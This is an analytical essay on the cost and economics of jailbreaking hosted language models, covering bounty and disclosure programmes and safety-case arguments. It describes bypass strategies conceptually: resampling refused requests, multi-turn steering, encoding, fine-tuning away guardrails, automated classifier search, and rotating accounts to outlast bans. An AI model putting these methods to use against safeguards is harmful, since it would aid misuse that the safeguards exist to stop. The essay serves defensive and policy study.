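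Random sampling alone can cause a model to comply with a request it has already refused. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the service draws from those probabilities. Refusal training makes a harmful reply unlikely but rarely makes it impossible. If the service removed the randomness by always choosing the most likely token, an identical request would get much the same reply each time, but rewording the request would still work.

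These failures may be more serious because the model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If training has mostly taught the model how to begin a refusal, a reply that opens by declining will usually go on declining, but a rare reply that opens by agreeing may continue into a full answer, because the training did little to make the model stop later. A model that could recognise the danger partway through and stop would turn some of these rare replies into harmless fragments. Classifiers that read the output as it appears do this from outside the model.

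Persisting works differently because the attempts are no longer independent. Xu and colleagues describe multi-turn attacks as gradually steering the model by building up context. The log-odds framework of Wolf and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large the effect can be. If the log odds of a harmful reply start at $-7$, a probability of about 0.09%, and each turn raises them by 1, the probability reaches 50% on the eighth turn. Eight resends at the original probability would have less than a 1% chance in total of producing a harmful reply.

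The same arithmetic can favour the defender, because each refusal lowers the odds of a harmful answer later. If each refusal lowers the log odds by 1, the chance of ever getting a harmful answer is about 0.14%, however long the user continues. A user who insists after a refusal may therefore do worse than one who starts again, while a user whose early questions all get answers can do much better than either. These numbers are invented, and real conversations won't shift the odds by the same amount at every turn, but they show how the same mechanism can lead a model to keep refusing in one conversation and gradually start complying in another.

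Many current models reason at length before they reply, which gives them a chance to notice a harmful purpose. Halder and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues, which found that giving two of OpenAI's early reasoning models more time to think made many attacks less successful, though with important exceptions. Where longer reasoning helps, it lowers $p$. If $p$ falls tenfold, an attacker needs ten times as many attempts, which is a real obstacle for a person but only a modest one for a program.

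Reasoning should help most with requests that are plainly harmful once the model has thought about them, because it can then refuse them every time. The model may judge a borderline request differently on each attempt, and an attacker needs it to comply only once. Astra's high refusal rates don't show how much reasoning contributes, because OpenAI credits them to new robustness training.

### When each failure can lead to a ban

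So far the attacker has been able to fail any number of times without consequences. On a hosted service, the company can close the account. Let $b$ now be the chance of a ban after each failed attempt, and $S$ the chance that an account gets a harmful answer before the company bans it. The first attempt succeeds with probability $p$. If it fails and the account survives, the attacker is back at the starting position, so

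$$S = p + (1-p)(1-b)\,S, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad S = \frac{p}{p+b-pb}.$$

With $p$ at 0.1% and $b$ at 1%, an attacker limited to one account has about a 9% chance ($S$) of ever succeeding. The average account makes about 91 attempts before it succeeds or gets banned. Without bans, the attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding within a thousand attempts.

An attacker who can open new accounts still needs 1,000 attempts on average, but has to spread them over about 11 accounts. If an attempt costs $c$ and an account costs $A$, the expected total is

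$$\frac{c}{p} + \frac{A}{S} \approx \frac{c+bA}{p} + A .$$

The risk of a ban adds $bA$ to the expected cost of each attempt. Suppose an attempt costs $0.05 and a new account costs $20. The 1,000 attempts then cost $50 and the accounts about $220, for a total of $270. Without bans, a single account would be enough and the total would be $70, so the attack is still cheap with bans. Bans become a serious obstacle only if replacing an account is expensive or slow, for example because the company checks identity documents, or if the company can recognise the same person behind several accounts.

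The 1% is an assumption, because companies don't publish the chance of a ban. OpenAI says its thresholds differ between products and change over time. Repeated attempts to get usable help with biological or chemical harm, or to chain together software exploits, can count against an account. A ban is the most severe response, but the company may also monitor the account more closely, limit its access to advanced capabilities or apply stricter blocking.

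Treating a user more strictly can be effective even if the account stays open. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk. Suppose $p$, the chance that an attempt succeeds, starts at 0.1% and falls to 0.01% after 20 refusals. The chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts is then only 11%, and the attacker may not realise that the odds have changed.

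An attacker who resends refused requests through someone else's app can be hard to single out. A business that builds an app on OpenAI's models may send requests from thousands of customers through one account, and banning that account would cut off all of them. OpenAI lets such businesses attach an identifier to each end user's traffic so that it can act against one person, but using the identifier is optional.

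Companies also can't simply ban people after a few refusals, because classifiers block harmless requests too. If each block carried a 1% risk of a ban, a biologist whose legitimate work triggered 100 blocks would have a 63% chance of losing the account. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool for this reason, and offers vetted researchers and security professionals separate access with fewer restrictions. A company that can distinguish those users from attackers more accurately can set a higher risk of a ban for everyone else.

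## What a jailbreak is worth once it has been found

Most of the time and money that testers report goes into finding a jailbreak, which somebody has to do only once. How much time and money later users spend depends on whether they can get a copy and how long it keeps working. The jailbreak's value to them also depends on the quality of the answers, because some jailbreaks make a model noticeably worse at the task.

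### Spreading the discovery cost

Averaged over every use of a jailbreak,

$$\text{cost per use} = \frac{\text{discovery cost}}{\text{number of uses}} + \text{running cost}.$$

The running cost of a jailbreak is the money spent on each use, such as on tokens, failed attempts and replacement accounts. Suppose an expert who charges $200 an hour finds a jailbreak in seven hours. The discovery cost is $1,400, or $1.40 per use over a thousand uses. If each use also costs $0.05 in tokens, the total is $1.45 per use.

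A novice who gets a free copy of a jailbreak pays only the $0.05 if the copy works without the finder's skill, as many seem to. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. They could apply each one with a fixed template. Getting the best answers still took some trial and error. The researchers tried ten ways of posing each question, and none was best for more than a fifth of the jailbreaks.

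Companies can limit the number of uses by repairing the safeguard. Suppose each use has a probability $d$ of alerting the company, people make $u$ uses a day in total, and a repair takes $T$ days after the first alert. The expected number of uses is then about

$$\frac{1}{d} + uT .$$

If each use of the $1,400 jailbreak has a 1% chance of triggering an alert, and the repair then takes a week, one person using it ten times a day gets about 170 uses, at $8.24 each before running costs. A thousand people each using it at that rate get about 70,100 uses in total, at two cents each.

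Cutting the repair time to one day would reduce the shared total almost sevenfold, to 10,100, but the private total only from 170 to 110. The private user gets most of those uses before the company detects the jailbreak, so better detection matters more in the private case. A finder who wants to keep using a jailbreak therefore has good reason to keep it secret. Selling copies brings in money, but each buyer may alert the company or resell the method.

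A jailbreak stays out of novices' hands only while the people who know it keep it secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on the social network X. They also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, which suggests that the skill can spread as well as finished methods. A company can also read a public post and block the method, so publication may give many people an easy jailbreak for only a short time.

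Similarly, Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks has separate scores for how easily an attacker can obtain a technique and how much effort it takes to use.

### How much worse the answers get

Capability loss is the drop in quality that the jailbreak itself causes. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define it as

$$\frac{A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{base}}},$$

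where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the model's accuracy without refusals or a jailbreak, and $A_{\text{jailbroken}}$ is its accuracy on the questions it answers under the jailbreak. A model that falls from 90% to 60% has lost a third of its capability. Refusals don't count towards the loss, so a jailbreak can rarely work and still have a loss of zero.

The quality of a jailbroken model's answers to dangerous requests is hard to measure, because few people can judge them and outsiders rarely have a version of the model without safeguards. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school maths problems. They then used eight kinds of jailbreak to make the models answer.

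Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model normally solved 94% of the maths problems. Under one attack, in which a second model rewrites the request, it lost 91% of that accuracy and solved only about 8%. Other attacks caused almost no loss, so the refusal training had not damaged the model's ability. Attacks that got past refusals equally often could differ greatly in how much worse they made the answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku, tested on maths problems reworded to sound dangerous, lost up to 26% of its accuracy.

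Zhu and colleagues ran a larger test on newer models, applying their 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mainly in biology. Averaged over the jailbreaks and question sets, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points), while Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort lost 7.7% (7.1 points).

One reason is that 19 of the 28 jailbreaks encode the text, so the model has to decode the question before it can answer. Opus 4.5 could decode some text that Haiku could not. Every model more capable than Haiku had much less trouble with jailbreaks that don't use encoding.

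The two studies had conflicting results on whether stronger models lose less performance when jailbroken. Nikolić and colleagues compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that most attacks caused similar losses at all three sizes. Some of their attacks reworded the question, and if the rewording drops a needed fact, a better model can't recover it. The jailbreaks in the Anthropic study disguise the question but mostly leave its content intact. That could explain the conflicting results, although the studies also used different models and questions, and nobody has run both sets of attacks on the same models.

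#### Recall and reasoning

The loss was also larger on the question set that needed more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues measured how much reasoning a set needs by comparing an unjailbroken model's accuracy when it reasons first with its accuracy when it answers immediately. The gap was 1 percentage point on a set of biology questions that mostly test recall, and 25 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across all the models, jailbreaks caused a loss of 12.0% on the biology questions and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

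Zhu and colleagues suggest that following a complicated jailbreak uses some of the capacity the model needs for reasoning, and that small errors then build up over several steps. They didn't test this explanation. For each of the three strongest models, the rank correlation between a question set's reasoning gap and its loss was 0.90, with a reported $p$-value of 0.04. But with only five question sets, an exact two-sided test gives a $p$-value of about 0.08, and the researchers call the pattern suggestive.

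Even a modest loss of accuracy could matter in a long project. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model normally gets each one right 90% of the time, and the attacker can't spot or correct mistakes. The chance of getting all ten right is about 35%. A 7.7% loss at each step reduces that chance to 16%, and a 33.1% loss reduces it to 0.6%. Real tasks allow some checking, so the effect would usually be smaller. In a preliminary test on a task where the model acts over many steps, some of the jailbreaks caused an average loss of 40% in a version of Opus 4.6 trained without refusals.

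#### Why developers shouldn't count on it

Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to rely on the capability lost to a jailbreak when arguing that a model is safe to release. The researchers expect future models to lose even less capability. A percentage loss can also be a poor guide to how much ability remains, since a jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum effort still scored higher on every question set than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

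An attacker can choose whichever working jailbreak reduces the model's performance least, so an average over 28 jailbreaks, most of which no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, doesn't represent the loss an attacker faces. The automated technique that the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%, and it got between 92% and 100% of harmful test requests past the classifiers on the three protected models. Some complicated disguises also evaded the classifiers more than half the time, but they reduced the models' ability by about a third. Capability loss may therefore limit attackers who have only these cruder methods.

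The researchers work at Anthropic and tested only its models, so the pattern may not hold for other companies' models. Commercial bias is probably a smaller concern, because the conclusion removes a possible argument for the safety of Anthropic's products. The questions were also harmless and multiple-choice, whereas a person attempting something dangerous would need long written instructions, in which an error may be harder to notice.

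### Detecting and repairing a jailbreak

A company may learn of a jailbreak from a report, a public post or its own monitoring. It can then collect examples, train a classifier to recognise them, and check that it doesn't block too many harmless requests.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well this works when the defender has seen very few attacks. They used six types of attack on GPT-4o and two smaller open models, each with a classifier that screened the input. They took one successful example of each type, had a language model write about a thousand imitations of each, and trained the classifier on them. New attacks of the same type then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Most of the benefit came from the imitations. The average success rate after training was 12% without them and about 1.3% with them.

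The repair was weaker against variants. Peng and colleagues had prepared a modified version of each attack that was not used to train the classifier, and the success rate of these variants fell by a factor of just over 15. This is a large improvement from so little information, but an attacker who can resend requests freely might make up for it by trying about 15 times as often. The variants were also fixed in advance, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the repair works may be able to design new attacks around it.

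They describe four conditions that help rapid repair prevent real harm: the company finds the jailbreak early, it deploys the repair quickly, the repair works on new versions of the attack, and each failure is fairly harmless. If an attacker needs weeks of help, a repair after two days can stop most of the project, but if a single answer is enough, the repair comes too late. The number of uses in the earlier formula is therefore a poor measure of danger when one use can do most of the damage.

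Training a better classifier doesn't fix every bypass. Bugs in the surrounding software can also let harmful output through, as one did in Anthropic's 2025 bounty test, so Cunningham and colleagues recommend testing the system end to end. Anthropic also acknowledges that some jailbreaks could exploit a basic ability of the model and take a long time to patch.

#### How long a repair takes

Amazon researchers found a bypass of the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon took its findings to US officials on the evening of 11 June 2026. The government imposed export controls the next day, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. By 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Access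 had returned by 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

These 18 days are a poor guide to how long ordinary repairs take. The model's return also depended on the government, so the classifier may have been ready earlier. Nobody could use the jailbreak in the meantime because the model was offline, whereas a company that keeps its service running leaves users exposed until the repair is in place.

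The 99% figure covers only the specific technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic gives no figure for variants, and Peng and colleagues' results suggest that the new classifier would probably block them less reliably. The new classifier also flags ordinary users' harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and it is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It doesn't promise a repair time for less severe cases. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that policymakers and the public can't see how quickly companies respond, and they want regular figures on how long each company takes to fix a jailbreak.

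Google thinks fixing problems like jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it considers a disclosure programme the wrong solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Experiments by Peng and colleagues support this for known attacks and close variants. Google's position is more plausible for the underlying weakness, since a company can block one attack after another without making the model better at recognising new ones.

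### What happens to a report

Many AI companies have no way for outside researchers to report a jailbreak. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting security flaws. Jailbreaks were eligible in 27% of cases, compared with 71% for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads. Many of these companies build apps on somebody else's model and may be unable to fix it themselves.

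The largest developers can, and their arrangements differ widely. The table shows what Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026.

| Company | How to report a jailbreak | Terms or response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) | Bounty programme, by application | Paid; no disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic (cyber, Fable 5) | Programme open to anyone | Unpaid; publication allowed once the timing is agreed; finders may tell other affected companies |
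| OpenAI (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) | Bounty programme, by application | Confidentiality agreement covers prompts, answers and findings |
| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form in the product | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Email address | Automated reply to one serious report |
| Meta | Excludes jailbreaks from its security reporting | None offered |

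The SpaceXAI entry is based on one case, described by Barton-Cooper from his own experience. In October 2025 he sent the company a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only the automated reply. Gleave also has a stake in the subject because he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers.

They mainly complain that many companies have no suitable channel for reports, that confidentiality agreements are too broad, and that companies grade the severity of reports themselves. Anthropic confirms that it pays bounties on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the answers are. A company that advertises its resistance to jailbreaks has some incentive to grade a successful one as minor, and an outsider who can't see the rubric has little basis for an appeal.

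Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and claim that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving chemical or biological weapons. This seems slightly too strong for Anthropic, which gave an email address for reporting safety problems when it announced an earlier bounty in 2024. But an address alone doesn't guarantee a reply or protect the researcher from losing their account for breaking the usage rules.

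Bounty rules can also exclude jailbreaks that are useful to an attacker. According to a forum post, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, OpenAI's safety bounty requires a flaw to be reproducible at least half the time. A jailbreak that works once in ten attempts would not qualify, even though an attacker would need only ten attempts on average to succeed. The post also says that the programme had rewarded six flaws since July 2025 and that its recent payouts averaged $250, the minimum. Its writer thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust.

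#### How much to keep secret

Anthropic's disclosure terms for people who break its safeguards are stricter than the ones it follows when it finds flaws in other people's software. If a software maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the flaw to an outside coordinator. It generally publishes full technical details 30 days after a patch is available. Its bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks has no date after which finders may publish.

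There is a reasonable argument for treating jailbreaks somewhat differently from software flaws. A software patch usually removes the flaw, but a repaired classifier may still miss variants of a jailbreak, and the same jailbreak may work on another company's model. Publishing the exact prompt could therefore help attackers even after the first company has fixed the problem.

This argument doesn't justify keeping the information from other affected companies or from governments. If a jailbreak works on three companies' models and the finder is allowed to tell only one, the other two may not start a repair until they discover it themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that full prompts and harmful answers should stay secret, but they want finders to be free to inform governments and other affected companies, and to describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set waiting period.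 Anthropic's cyber programme already allows much of this, so Anthropic evidently thinks such terms can work for at least one dangerous subject.

Very strict terms may also drive researchers away. Some Hacker News users objected to the confidentiality agreement for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty, and one said that signing it was a lot to ask. A researcher who stays out of the programme might publish a jailbreak, sell it or do nothing with it. Companies may have their own reason to avoid reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a known risk could later help people sue the developer for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't show that this motive explains any particular company's silence.

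Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the UK AI Security Institute argued in September 2025 that bounty and disclosure programmes could help, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports. According to Professional Security, they also warned that companies may mishandle reports if they don't set up proper processes first.

A common format would make reports easier to check and pass on. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes that each report include steps to reproduce the flaw and how often the harmful output appears, and that the format help identify flaws affecting several systems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by a published standard and notify every affected company at once. Researchers at several US universities released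 a tool called FLARE-AI in July 2026 that sends reports to CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated software repairs since 1988. The tool is at an early stage, and companies don't have to act on the reports it sends.

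## Is a costly bypass protection enough?

A developer that can't rule out a jailbreak can still try to make one too expensive to find. The argument that this is protection enough has five premises:

- Attackers have limited time, skill, computing power and money.
- The cost that testers measure is close to what an attacker would have to spend.
- This cost is more than the attackers of concern are willing to spend.
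- They have no cheaper way to get the same help.
- The cost stays high for long enough.

If all five are true, the attackers of concern get no harmful help even though a bypass exists. The argument can succeed for one kind of attacker and fail for another. Needing seven hours of expert work might stop a lone amateur, for example, but not a government.

### An old idea in computer security

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to compare the cost of getting around a protection mechanism with the resources of a potential attacker. They thought this principle, known as the work factor, applied only imperfectly to computers.

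The idea that a hard bypass is protection enough applies best in cryptography. Each extra bit in a secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, and the user hardly notices the difference. If a computer can try every key in one day, adding 20 bits raises the time to about 2,900 years. Developers of language models have no comparable setting. They can train a better classifier or block more requests, but nobody can calculate how much longer it will then take to find a jailbreak, so testers have to attack the system to find out.

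Vassilev's existence proof puts no limit on the attacker's search, but in NIST's announcement he says the goal is a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He recommends constant red-teaming and continuous updates. He also recommends preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds, so he evidently doesn't expect the cost to stop everyone. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports that he considers the expense of these measures necessary for partial security.

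According to the same article, Vassilev said that finding unknown flaws in conventional software has often required resources on the scale of a nation-state. Language models may be easier to break. He also said that people can hide a harmful purpose in ordinary language in a practically limitless number of ways, and the UK AI Security Institute's experts have needed hours to find jailbreaks.

### From testers' hours to expected harm

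A developer who uses this argument to decide whether to release a model has to connect the cost of a bypass to the harm it might lead to. One way to do this is with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that a model lacks the ability to help with something dangerous or, if it has that ability, that safeguards prevent misuse.

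Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the argument about safeguards for a hypothetical developer. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute. Their developer goes through five steps:

1. Experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. Red team members try to get answers, and the developer records how many requests each person fulfils as the hours pass.
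3. A separate team measures how long it takes to replace a banned account. The developer adds this time to the red team's totals whenever the service would have banned someone.
4. The developer combines the results to estimate how much longer a harmful project would take with the safeguards on.
5. The developer compares this with experts' estimates of how long attackers would keep working, and calculates the expected harm.

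The expected harm per year is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt ,$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts per year and $D$ is the damage from a successful one. The function $p(t)$ gives the chance of success after working for time $t$, and $f(t)$ describes how long attackers are willing to work.

Safeguards affect the result by delaying the attacker. Suppose an attacker can use $Q$ answers a day, and that getting $r$ answers past the safeguards takes an extra $E(r)$ days. Then

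$$p_{\text{guarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unguarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

An attacker with $r$ answers has the same chance of success as before but takes $E(r)$ days longer to get there.

In an invented example, attackers attempt a project ten times a year. An attacker who finishes it has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. Finishing takes 40 days with the model (200 answers at five a day) or 200 days without it.

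| Situation | Days needed | Attempts that last this long | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer doesn't release the model | 200 | 2% | $20 million |
| Release without safeguards | 40 | 30% | $300 million |
| Release with safeguards that add 60 days | 100 | 10% | $100 million |
| Release with safeguards, but a free universal jailbreak is available | 40 | 30% | $300 million |

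Clymer and colleagues subtract the harm that would happen even if the model were not released. Releasing the model therefore adds $80 million in harm a year with working safeguards and $280 million without them. The developer releases it only if the added harm is below a threshold set beforehand.

In this example, a universal jailbreak that takes seven hours to find would add about one working day to a 40-day project, leaving the expected damage almost unchanged. The times experts report are short compared with the projects that worry people most. Safeguards would deter someone planning a project of several weeks only if that person were far slower than an expert or if bans added a lot of time. Testers have published little about how long non-experts take or how much time bans add.

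To be cautious, Clymer and colleagues require a red team more skilled, on average, than the attackers. They also admit that the calculation is a toy model with very uncertain inputs and some false assumptions. For instance, they treat attempts as independent, although one attacker may give a jailbreak to another. (Their printed formula for a world without the model also uses the success curve for the unguarded model, apparently by mistake.) The calculation is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for producing a reliable figure.

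### Whether the measured cost is the real one

Every attacker has limited resources, an assumption cryptography also relies on. But a developer's safeguards have to withstand everyone who tries to bypass them. If 200 people search for a jailbreak and each has a 1% chance of finding one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. Anyone who succeeds can then share the jailbreak with the others.

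It is harder to show that testers have measured what a determined attacker would spend. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, adaptively attacked 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

| Type of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
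|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Over 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | 71% for one, over 90% for the others |
| Hidden checks | 2 | 76% to 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

Two of the defences that used extra instructions had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard test. The researchers ran a public contest with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario. On a subset of these scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A low success rate for fixed attacks is therefore poor evidence that a defence is hard to bypass.

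This result is limited evidence about jailbreaks. Only two of the 12 defences were mainly designed to stop them, and the researchers tested the rest against prompt injection. Some of the automated attacks also used a filter's confidence score, which a company wouldn't normally show to users. Above all, Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and didn't try to measure how hard each defence was to break. They showed that the original tests were too weak, but some of these defences might still be expensive to bypass.

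A defence that a cluster of chips can break in 24 hours lacks the kind of security that cryptography provides. It can still protect a model if breaking it costs more than the attacker would pay. At the rental price used earlier, $2 an hour per chip, a hundred chips would cost $4,800 for the day, which would stop some attackers but not others.

A developer can answer the objection by using adaptive testers, as Anthropic and the UK institute do. Their figures in hours are better evidence of how much effort an attacker needs than FAR.AI's $14,200 bound, which comes only from fixed attacks. But even a good adaptive test measures only what its own testers could do, and someone may later find an easier method.

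### Who would pay

Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. FAR.AI's lower bound on the cost of a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is less than half that, so such a jailbreak may still be within a novice's budget. Its estimate for Grok and Gemini, outside biology, is a few hundred dollars, which is well within that budget. Anthropic's top bounty of $35,000 is slightly above the novice's limit, but an unclaimed bounty doesn't show what a jailbreak would cost.

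Skill may limit a novice more than money does, unless a finished jailbreak is for sale. The hypothetical developer in the safety case therefore watches black markets and buys any jailbreak whose price falls to what a novice might pay. Watching the markets would test the premise directly, because a working jailbreak on sale for $5,000 would refute it. But buying jailbreaks might encourage people to find more to sell.

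Other attackers have far more resources. Timm and colleagues cite reports that lone attackers have used AI models to plan shootings and bombings, that terrorist groups have used them in their operations, and that states have used them for cyberattacks. A state could hire a team as good as the UK institute's, and even a small organisation could put more effort into finding a bypass than went into most published tests. Five people working full time for a year would work about 8,500 hours, while all the participants in Anthropic's first bounty test together worked an estimated 4,720.

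Clymer and colleagues leave states out by assuming that the model adds serious risk only by helping novices. That assumption is plausible for a government that already employs weapons scientists and would gain little from a chatbot, but less so for cyberattacks, if states are already using commercial models for them. The argument that a costly bypass is protection enough doesn't apply to a state that wants the model's help.

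A single successful attack may also be enough to cause a catastrophe. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that one attack using advanced AI could kill thousands or even millions. Suppose a costly bypass deters 990 of 1,000 would-be attackers. That probably prevents most of the harm if the crime is fraud. But if the crime is a biological attack, the remaining ten may account for most of the danger because they are likely to be the most determined and best funded, in which case expected harm falls by much less than 99%.

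One reply is that a jailbreak is only one step in such an attack. The attacker still has to obtain materials and do difficult practical work, and safeguards add further delay. This reply is good when an attacker needs weeks of help. But Clymer and colleagues say their safety case is difficult to make when a few requests could cause serious harm. They also leave open what to do about harms that develop too quickly for the developer to respond.

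### Cheaper routes

An attacker who finds one model too hard to jailbreak can switch to another, which is called substitution. Let $B_i$ be the cost of bypassing the safeguards on model $i$, and let $L_i$ be the extra cost of working with its answers if they are worse than the best available, whether because the model is weaker or because the jailbreak impairs it. An attacker who knows these costs will spend

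$$\min_i\,(B_i + L_i).$$

Suppose the best model costs $14,200 to jailbreak, while a weaker one costs $100 but makes mistakes that cost the attacker another $5,000 in lost time and materials. The attacker will choose the weaker model and spend $5,100. Raising the cost of jailbreaking the best model to $100,000 would not change what this attacker spends, but adding $1,000 to the cost of jailbreaking the weaker one would raise it to $6,100.

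FAR.AI found large gaps between hosted models in the price of a bypass, which makes this a practical problem. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists could shop around. They propose a minimum standard under which every leading developer would adopt defences that others have already published and deployed, with the aim that none of the listed types of attack reliably produces dangerous help. Meeting the standard would remove the cheapest hosted options, though it wouldn't prove that a model is secure.

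The easier route may even be another product from the same company, since some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples. Help Net Security reports Stanford research in which fine-tuning bypassed the guardrails of two older models, Claude Haiku in 72% of cases and GPT-4o in 57%. The UK AI Security Institute warns more generally that fine-tuning access, or an interface without some of the usual safeguards, may create weaknesses that are hard to fix.

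Better safeguards on hosted models don't stop an attacker from downloading a model and removing its refusals. Downloadable models have been less capable than the best hosted ones, though. Citing outside data, the UK institute put the lag at four to eight months in December 2025. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* puts the gap between the frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. On either estimate, an attacker who can't jailbreak today's best model may be able to download one about as good in less than a year.

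Toner explains why developers and governments can't prevent this indefinitely. The cost of building the most advanced model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Keeping a particular dangerous ability away from everyone would therefore require controls that become more intrusive and less effective over time.

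#### What the delay is worth

The UK institute replies that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models still delay misuse. This delay is part of what the institute and Toner call an adaptation buffer, the period between when defenders know or expect that AI will have a dangerous ability and when malicious users can use it. Society can prepare during this period.

Suppose researchers foresee a dangerous ability a year before any model has it, and a downloadable model acquires it six months after the first hosted one. If every hosted model with the ability is too costly to jailbreak, the buffer lasts 18 months. If the first hosted model is easy to jailbreak, the buffer lasts 12 months. Safeguards can therefore add up to six months. But if a single badly defended rival gains the ability two months after the first model, the buffer lasts only 14 months even if the first company's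 safeguards are good, so four of those six months are lost.

Toner suggests using the time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, develop broadly effective vaccines, and help operators of critical infrastructure improve their defences. She offers these as illustrations and says she isn't an expert in biosecurity or cybersecurity. Some of these projects could easily take longer than six months. The Knight First Amendment Institute concludes that such a short delay makes investment in resilience urgent. Toner also says that the buffer may be too short, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

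*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also argues for adaptation as a complement to controls on what models can do. In the safety-case formula, adaptation reduces the damage $D$ or the chance of success $p$ without changing the cost of a bypass, so it helps even against an attacker who has a perfect jailbreak or a downloaded model.

The buffer is a good reason to make the best models hard to jailbreak. But this reasoning supports a more modest conclusion than the original argument, because it assumes that attackers will eventually have an easier route. The safeguards are therefore worth more if somebody uses the delay to prepare.

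### How long the cost stays high

A jailbreak can become much cheaper when a program does work that used to need an expert. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that its automated search cost about $330 for 660,000 queries against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and about $210 for 800,000 queries against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. People had previously spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers, with only one full success. At the $115 an hour used earlier, that much expert time would cost over $425,000.

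The low price covers only the final search. The institute spent months developing the technique, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. Four weeks of that researcher's time would cost $18,400 at the same rate, over 50 times as much as the search. The institute withheld some details and didn't release its code, so most attackers would have to do at least this much work themselves.

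The institute also used accounts that were exempt from bans. If a company closed each account after an average of 1,000 queries, the search against Anthropic's classifiers would have used up 660 accounts. At $20 each, those accounts would have cost $13,200, or 40 times the stated price of $330. Both companies have since added countermeasures designed for this attack, so the $330 and $210 prices are for earlier versions of their systems.

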